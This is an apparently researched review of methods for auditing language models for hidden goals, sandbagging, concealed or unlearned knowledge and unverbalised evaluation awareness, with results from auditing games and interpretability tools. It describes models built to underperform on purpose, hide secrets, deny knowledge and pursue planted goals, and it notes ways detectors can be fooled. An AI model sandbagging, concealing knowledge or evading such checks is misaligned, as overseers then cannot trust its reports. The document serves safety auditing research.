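The figures could also change with a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, and much stronger models are now available. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. A stronger agent might use the white-box tools better or need them less. In *Would This Change Your Answer* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three activation-reading tools and found that they did not help it predict what would change a model's naturally occurring behaviours, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

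### Training a model to report on itself

A later method slightly raised the success rate on AuditBench. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama, then trained a single small set of extra weights that made each copy describe its own behaviour. They added these weights to the AuditBench models, which had not been used to train the weights, and let the investigator agent question the models.

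The agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool, but the current version of the AuditBench paper gives 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the improvement may be as little as one percentage point. Still, the add-on produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, which suggests that the information can often be extracted.

Its results on the replicated reward-model goal show that a model can admit to quirks without revealing the goal behind them. Over 100 general questions, the model admitted to 16 of its 52 biases with the add-on and two without it. Even with the add-on, it never said that it was trying to earn high scores from reward models. An auditor could have confirmed all 16 admissions and reported them accurately without learning why the model had those biases.

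Shenoy and colleagues also found a high false-positive rate. On models without the behaviours used in its training, the add-on tends to falsely report behaviours from that training, and the problem is especially bad on the original Llama model. If a regulator received such a self-report about a sound model, somebody would have to check every behaviour it listed.

The method is also weaker on faults that were in the model before the researchers made their copies. The model described an AuditBench behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when the researchers planted it after training the add-on, but in 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already in the starting model. A goal that a company's model acquired during its main training would also be in the starting model, unless the auditor could start from an earlier version without the goal.

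### Testing for one suspected goal

An auditor might learn more by testing a model for a particular hidden behaviour than by asking whether it has any. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a suspected behaviour by trying to teach it to the model. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn to show it openly more easily than one that does not.

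To measure this, they score the behaviour after limited fine-tuning and divide by the score after fine-tuning with all the trainable weights:

recovered elicitability = score with limited weights / score with all weights

A value near 1 means that the small change brought out nearly all of the behaviour. The model learns nothing if too few weights can change, but if too many can, every model learns the behaviour and the difference between models disappears. The useful share of weights was usually between 3% and 25%.

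Researchers tested the method on five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious dangers, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. The other never misbehaved. Ten black-box attacks, including prefilling and role-play, failed to distinguish the two models. Limited fine-tuning distinguished them in all five pairs, without using the instruction that triggered the behaviour.

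It also separated seven AuditBench models, in versions built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, from ordinary Qwen3-14B. Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven because they showed their behaviour clearly. The examples did not have to match the behaviour exactly. For the model sceptical of AI legislation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment.

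The method also gave sensible results on a natural flaw. Researchers had earlier found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

Such a test could run without an investigator, and its comparison with sound models partly supplies what AuditBench lacks. But a company's newest model may have no sound counterpart to compare it with. Comparing several behaviours within one model avoids that problem, though some behaviours are harder to learn than others. All five small models struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so secretly. An auditor would also need a threshold for raising an alarm, and error rates for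 that threshold on many more models.

Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other techniques in a realistic audit. Even if it did well in one, someone would have to choose which behaviours to test. A suite could test several hundred overnight, but a clean result would be evidence only about those behaviours and perhaps closely related ones, not about a goal that nobody had thought to test for.

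## Claims about dangerous knowledge and concealed abilities

An auditor can start looking for dangerous knowledge more easily than for a hidden goal, because they can name the subject and write exam questions about it. But a low score can have several explanations.

Suppose a company reports that its model "lacks dangerous knowledge of virology" and cites the model's score of 26% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%. The company might mean only that the model does not show the knowledge when asked in this way, which the exam directly supports. It might mean that the model does not have the knowledge, so no other way of asking would bring it out. Or it might mean that the model could not easily regain the knowledge, even if fine-tuned on relevant texts.

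One of these claims can be true when another is false. A model that deliberately picks wrong answers is concealing knowledge it has, while a model trained without any virology papers may lack that knowledge but acquire it after a few hours of fine-tuning. A company can control who fine-tunes a model that users can reach only through its servers. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so a regulator needs to know what knowledge the model could gain that way.

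### Why a represented concept is not yet an ability

A probe might show that a model's activations distinguish questions about dangerous pathogens from questions about gardening. A model needs that distinction to refuse the dangerous questions, so the probe could succeed on a safe model too. To help someone carry out a dangerous procedure, a model would also have to recall the right steps, put them in order and notice when one had gone wrong.

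*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how earlier researchers tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They removed the probe's direction from the model's activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. Probes can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers compare them with probes trained on random labels.

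A model may also be unable to report what a probe can read. For *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, researchers trained probes on a model to detect whether a machine had a fault and which fault it was. When they asked the model the same questions about the same cases, its answers were unreliable.

A failed probe also does not show that knowledge is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information present in a model from information that a linear probe can extract. A more complex probe might find what a linear one misses.

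Sometimes, however, a probe is enough for misuse. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied a model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded many viruses from its training data. Linear probes could still extract signals relevant to misuse from the model's activations, and anyone with the weights could train such probes. Fine-tuning also quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge.

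### The UK sandbagging game

A low score might also come from sandbagging. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of an auditing game about whether auditors can tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability. Taylor and colleagues formed two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests, which covered general reasoning, coding, science questions, computer security puzzles and tic-tac-toe. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

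Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The red team had trained them to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The trigger let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak only on the security puzzles. The other three models were benign, but two had distracting habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model, padded to look larger.

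To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%, and give clear evidence for every accusation. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Blue team's estimate, second phase |
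|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. In the first phase it wrongly flagged all three benign models and cleared only Cedar, a sandbagger, which it described as "the only model that should be deployed". Its correct verdict on Oak rested partly on a mistake, because it was most suspicious of Oak's general reasoning, where Oak was not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates to meet the rules for winning.

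In the first phase, the team relied mostly on prompting. It expected new prompts to improve a model hiding an ability more than a benign one. But Cedar improved less than Yew, and apparently unrelated prompts sometimes raised the scores of benign models. Yew also looked suspicious because it made more mistakes than the team expected from a large model.

In an easier practice game, the blue team had caught one of two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and accused none of the benign models, which had no distracting habits.

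### Why the blue team did not trust its probes

The blue team's deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, relative to both ordinary chat and a small model the team knew to be benign. No other model's scores rose so consistently. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were lower when the hidden trigger restored its abilities. The team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had relied on the probes, but it had good reasons to doubt them.

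Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab, and the team had no clean way to correct for this. They also set off the probes on Oak, where one probe produced a pattern nobody could interpret. The team had checked each probe by telling the model to sandbag and seeing whether the probe's score rose. That probe failed the check, so the team rightly ignored it. In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom write that they still do not know why the probes failed on Oak.

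Maple looked deceptive when the team compared its test scores with a small sample of ordinary chat. The effect disappeared when they later used a larger and more varied sample. An automated suite with the smaller sample built in could have raised a false alarm about Maple, with no researcher there to question the result.

Any such comparison also needs conversations in which the model is known to be honest. If its activations look deceptive in those conversations, its test scores will seem normal. Auditors can choose conversations that more closely resemble the tests, but then the model is more likely to be sandbagging in them too.

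After the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, they tried other internal methods. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes and still failed to detect Oak. A sparse autoencoder found active components related to errors, hedging and refusal in both sandbagging models. But in the original Llama model, the most active component during the tests was related to refusing an unethical request, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

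The AI Security Institute's earlier *Why we're working on white box control* reports that deception probes worked extremely well on a small model that researchers had told to sandbag on simple tasks. The probes did worse on a larger model and on a multi-stage coding task, where honest mistakes were also more common.

### Training on one correct demonstration

Training was the blue team's most effective method. For each test, the team took one example of a stronger model, Claude Opus, solving a problem that the audited model had struggled with. The team then trained the audited model on that example many times and kept the version that improved most. After this training, Cedar performed better than it had with its hidden trigger.

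The blue team ran out of time to try this on the security puzzles. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. A single demonstration therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but the blue team had confirmed this only for Cedar. The trigger raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the gain from training also overstated Oak's concealed ability.

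One worked example is unlikely to teach a model much science or programming, so a large gain suggests the model already had the ability. But benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it. Many models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always replied the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

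These gains are false positives if the auditor wants to know whether a model is sandbagging. They matter less as errors if the auditor wants to know whether the model could easily regain a dangerous ability. If one demonstration brings a model up to a dangerous level, a regulator should worry even if the model was not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, without first having to prove that it is there. The AI Security Institute's summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, adds that detection still matters because a sandbagging model may be deceptive in other ways.

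The demonstration has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one test usually improved its results on others, but training Oak on other tests did not improve its results on the security puzzles. An auditor who did not suspect those puzzles would have cleared Oak. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no perfect answer to demonstrate. Outside testers also often lack the access they need to train a model.

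Developers can use reinforcement learning when they have no demonstrations. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted this training, but training on good examples quickly restored the models' abilities.

Ten models and one blue team are too few for a statistical guarantee. Restoring both sandbagging models in the final game is consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%. Both came from the same Llama model, and every test had answers that were easy to check. A model that reasoned about how to hide its abilities might resist training better than Cedar and Oak, which had only learned to underperform. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, warn that success on models that give up their knowledge easily is weak evidence for the method.

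Researchers can also restore hidden abilities without training. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, compared each model's activations when it sandbagged with its activations when it answered honestly. They then shifted the activations at a single layer towards the honest ones. This restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs on three kinds of sandbagging model, with a median recovery of 96% of the lost accuracy. It failed on a fourth kind, which needed a different intervention. The researchers knew how to make each model answer honestly, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model usually would not.

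### Secrets that a model uses but denies knowing

A model can also conceal a single fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of one tool.

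When users asked ordinary questions, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same tools gave little or no help on the original models, so they were mostly detecting something that the secret-keeping training had added.

Black-box methods did better when users asked about the secret directly. The researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The white-box tools also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. None of the methods worked well on direct questions about the secret word.

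For a similar reason, a suite that tests for knowledge of a dangerous procedure with a direct question may record only the activations from a refusal. A task that requires the knowledge would be a better test.

An earlier draft made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained the models only on conversations related to the secret, which left the kind of constant signal that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly trained models. The researchers corrected this by adding unrelated conversations. Even the corrected models learned their secrets in a single round of training, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets acquired more naturally may be harder to find. A lens that can reveal one word may also be of little use for uncovering a procedure with many steps.

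Making the model write the user's messages worked well in this experiment but not in the UK game. The models in that game probably did not represent themselves as sandbagging, so there was no such knowledge for the method to reveal.

### Can auditors still find unlearned knowledge?

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. To test whether it works, researchers often use facts about invented authors. They can train a reference model that has never seen those facts and compare it with the unlearned one.

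Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 models made with eight unlearning methods. They asked questions that involved a forgotten author without naming the author, and kept only the cases in which the model did not give the name. They then checked whether the Jacobian lens ranked any part of the name among the top ten tokens in a chosen range of layers. If U, O and R are the shares of questions on which this happened for the unlearned, original and reference models, the score is:

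remaining access = (U − R) / (O − R)

For instance, if the name appears for 45% of questions in the unlearned model, 60% in the original and 10% in the reference model, the score is 35/50, or 0.7. A score of 0 means that the lens finds the name no more often than in a model that never learned the facts.

The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access than the reference model. Models with higher scores also regained knowledge in fewer training steps (a correlation of −0.70) when the researchers fine-tuned them on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. But the score could not predict which facts would return (an AUROC of 0.504, about chance). An auditor could therefore use it to compare models, but not to certify that a particular fact was gone.

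A stronger test checks whether the information left after unlearning can affect an answer. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, ran the original model on a question and replaced its activations at one layer with those of the reference model. They measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell, then repeated the test with activations from the unlearned model. If the first replacement lowers the log-probability by 2.0 and the second lowers it by 0.5, the unlearning has erased about a quarter of the knowledge at that layer. The final score is a weighted average over the layers that hold the knowledge.

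Lee and colleagues compared this score with 19 other measures. It best separated models that had seen the facts from models that had not, with an AUROC of 0.971. One measure that used only outputs reached 0.947, slightly better than the logit lens at 0.927, but brief retraining made the output measure much less reliable.

Song and colleagues also trained models to lower their Jacobian-lens score directly. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after fine-tuning rose from 28% to 39%. Lee and colleagues' measure barely changed, which suggests that the training made the knowledge harder for the lens to detect without removing it. A developer who trains a model to improve a suite's score could therefore get a better report even though the model has become worse.

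Both methods need a reference model that never learned the knowledge. Such a model is easy to obtain when the knowledge is about invented authors and the models are small, but a company testing its newest model might have to train a second one with no virology in its training data.

These results fit with other evidence that unlearning is often shallow. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a choice between leaving the knowledge recoverable and damaging the model's other abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) finds that changes made after the main training typically fail to remove unwanted knowledge deeply, and recommends filtering the training data. But Wei and colleagues' biology model shows that filtering does not guarantee that the knowledge will stay out.

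### Which claims internal evidence can support

An auditor can use exam questions and varied prompts to test whether a model shows dangerous knowledge, without access to its activations. Internal evidence is most useful for testing the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, though mainly for disproving it. If the lens repeatedly shows a name the model was trained to forget, and the same result does not appear in the reference model, the unlearning was probably incomplete. If the lens shows nothing, the model may still have the knowledge in a form the lens cannot read, or the prompts may not have led the model to use it.

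Training is the stronger test of whether a model could easily regain the knowledge, because it is what a misuser would try. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports such a test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. After fine-tuning meant to produce the worst case, gpt-oss performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 on a set of biology tests, and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model whose weights were already public. A regulator can use that comparison to judge how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what misusers could already do.

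Failed attempts to restore the knowledge are also only limited evidence that it is gone. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a white-box audit of this kind gives a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, since a better attack might recover more. An auditor should therefore state how much data, computing power and skill went into the attempt. Internal scores can help auditors decide which versions of a model to attack first, as long as the developer has not trained the model to lower them.

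## Tools that translate activations into text

Activation verbalisers describe a model's internal state in sentences, so an auditor who knows nothing about interpretability can read their output. This makes them closer to push-button use than any other tool. But a fluent description may be false, and the auditor can't observe the internal state directly to check it.

### How activation oracles learn to answer questions

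An activation oracle answers specific questions about another model's activations, such as how old a bank's chatbot takes a customer to be. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle from a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens and then the question. At each placeholder, the researchers added a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

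h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

They then trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to identify the instructions the model had received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive, or give the tokens just before or after the recorded ones.

An auditor's question about a hidden goal is unlike any of these, so the answer is useful only if the training carries over, which it does to some extent. The oracles had never seen the secret-keeping models made by Cywiński and colleagues, but an oracle named the secret word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

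An oracle could also succeed by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and guessing the answer from it. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, recorded activations from a prompt that gave only a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The prompt did not contain these facts, so the oracles were using more than its text. But the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

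*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) advises testing oracles on tasks that are hard for a monitor that reads only the text. Developers of interpretability suites could do the same, because an oracle that only repeats what the transcript shows adds nothing to an audit.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracle training needs examples with known answers, and nobody has these for a model's hidden goals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers.

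A natural language autoencoder has two parts, and both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one activation h, in the place where a word would normally enter the model, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the passages without seeing h and produces an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the two:

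L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if always returning the average gave an error of 0.5 and a reconstructor's error was 0.15, its score would be 0.7.

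Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and writes down what a language model might be attending to at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these notes from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the notes. The score after this stage is typically 0.3 to 0.4. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when its text leads to a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new texts. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

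This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The reconstructor never compares the text with the transcript or with what the model does next. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs produced garbled text while the score rose. The first stage, and a penalty for drifting from its style, keep the explanations in plain English. To check for a private code between the two parts, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

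### What verbalisers have found in audits

Anthropic used autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoders' explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

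In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal component contributes to an output, supported this account. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A suite that only searched the explanations for the word "deception" would have flagged this case without checking where the word appeared.

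In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave an autoencoder to an AI agent and had it audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a planted goal of pleasing reward models. The agent found the underlying goal in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read an explanation describing this as a known bias of reward models.

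This is an advance on sparse autoencoders, which in the same experiment revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them. However, the success depended on the choice of layer, which a fixed suite would have to set in advance. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located the relevant signal there. When an autoencoder was trained two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth they used for their general evaluations, its output mentioned particular biases but not reward models. A suite with that depth as its default would have missed the goal in this model.

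An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation, so translating the activation at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Someone also has to choose which parts of a long coding session to translate.

### Measuring evaluation awareness that a model does not express

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can mislead about how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without being asked 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

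Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but did not say so. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had a language model judge whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted the transcript as aware if at least one explanation did. On a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, Anthropic reports signs of awareness 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

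Nobody can observe what the model "believed" in these cases, so the researchers checked the readings indirectly. They varied conditions that should make the model more or less likely to recognise a test, and looked at whether the readings changed in the expected direction.

- They compared tests with ordinary use. Readings exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, the tool flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
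- They steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, the readings rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote test questions to look more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. Readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

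These checks are good evidence that the tool detects something that separates tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this need not be a belief about being tested. A signal for artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes in the same way. A model could recognise a benchmark's format without believing that it is being tested, yet the graders counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness.

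The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, independently, it would flag about 5% of transcripts when reading 50 tokens from each, and about 39% when reading 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed, and often missed it even at tokens right next to the model's remarks about being tested.

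Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that gives researchers something closer to a correct answer for each prompt. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. The model's use of the symbol depends on what it is told about its situation. When the system prompt said the interaction was not an evaluation, the model used the symbol in less than 1% of replies on every dataset.

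Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using tools that had not been trained on this model. They took the best of several versions of each tool. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUROC was 0.661 for a linear probe, 0.717 for the Jacobian lens and 0.632 for an activation oracle (guessing gives 0.5). This should have been a fairly easy case, because the model mostly responded to obvious cues such as exam-style answer formats. But the experiment covered only one model and did not include natural language autoencoders. Repeating it with them would give a first estimate of their error rates, which Anthropic's checks could not provide.

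Evaluation awareness is still common in newer models. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates "significant, and not always verbalized". A suite could use a verbaliser to compare its tests and give less weight to those that models recognise most often. If the verbaliser rarely detected awareness on a test, that would not show that the model had mistaken the test for real use.

### Invented details

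Verbalisers often describe things that are not in the input text. Given a poem about a man and a carrot, Anthropic's autoencoder quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the poem. Given a passage on Korean history, it named a historical source that is not in the passage.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common confabulation is in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by it. In one example from a Qwen autoencoder, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

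An unsupported claim could still be true of the model's internal state, since that state may include predictions or inferences that go beyond the text. The explanations also contained enough correct information for a reader who saw nothing else to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. They tend to get the general subject right even when the details are wrong, which makes the wrong details more believable.

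More training does not seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased with the reconstruction score. A modified training method slowed the increase, but it can still reward unsupported wording that helps recover the activation.

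### Why good reconstruction does not select for true explanations

Šekrst and Geld trace the problem to the information the reconstructor needs. Suppose an explanation says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score. The verbaliser could replace it with a false claim whose wording points to the same region of activation space without losing reward, and the description would still identify the activation correctly but be wrong about what it does.

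*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the same distinction for single claims, and includes false claims whose wording the reconstruction depends on. A developer who tested explanations by deleting claims and checking how the score changes would keep these false claims.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the idea on a released autoencoder. It compared the explanation of an activation from one conversation with explanations from other conversations, using the reconstructor to measure which came closest to the real activation. The right explanation came closest in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed a single claim in the right explanation, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", so that it no longer matched the conversation. The original came closer than the altered version only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, the 95%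 interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

The reconstructor had an advantage over any human reader because it could compare each version with the real activation. On the other hand, Denamganaï assumed that the unedited explanations were true. Autoencoders invent many details, so some of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another. In those cases neither version was true, which would push the result towards 50%. The experiment also covered only claims that a reader can check against the conversation, so it doesn't show how well the tool does on claims about a model's plans or goals.

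Interventions provide better evidence for some explanations. Opus 4.6 tends to complete a certain couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse" instead. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In a second experiment, they used a system prompt to promise the model a reward for even numbers, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Steering with a vector made by changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common.

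Šekrst and Geld accept that these internal states influence the output, but they don't accept that the experiments establish what the states are. The reward signal might be a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and steering would have the same effect in each case. An auditor may find the result useful without settling that question. But in both experiments, the researchers had a hypothesis about one token in one prompt and designed an edit to test it.

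### When training an oracle creates a blind spot

A tool can also fail by leaving out what the auditor wants to know. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of the small model Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. An oracle trained on activations from the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf", although they had expected it to become especially good at this.

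The effect was clearest with models that gave hints willingly and had been trained only on this game. An oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, named the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret 35% of the time. When the researchers hid both "leaf" and "moon" in one model, an oracle trained on a model with one of those secrets tended to miss that word.

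A linear probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, but the oracle's later layers made that word less likely to appear in the answer. Removing the changes that training had made to a group of middle layers partly reversed this effect.

This is a problem for a push-button suite, which has to refit its tools to each new model. If the model already has a secret when the refitting starts, the refitting could train the oracle to leave the secret out. An oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, from before it had the secret, might avoid this. The study covers only five words and one small model, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. Not every verbaliser trained on a flawed model develops this blind spot either. Anthropic's autoencoder started from the model with the planted goal and could still reveal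 it. A suite's makers would need to test for the problem by planting known secrets and refitting the tool in the usual way.

### Confidence that does not track accuracy

Auditors could tolerate frequent mistakes if the tool flagged doubtful answers. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess incorrectly and usually answer anyway because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

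Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared several methods of attaching a confidence score to an oracle's answer. They used models that hid one of 20 words, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The simplest method was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, although it was right in only 22% of cases.

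Two other methods did much better. One samples the answer 20 times and uses the share of samples that agree as the confidence. The other gives the oracle the list of 20 words and compares the probability it assigns to each. The last three columns of the table give each method's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model the oracle was built from | Right answers in free text | Oracle states a number | Agreement over 20 samples | Choice from 20 listed words |
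|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

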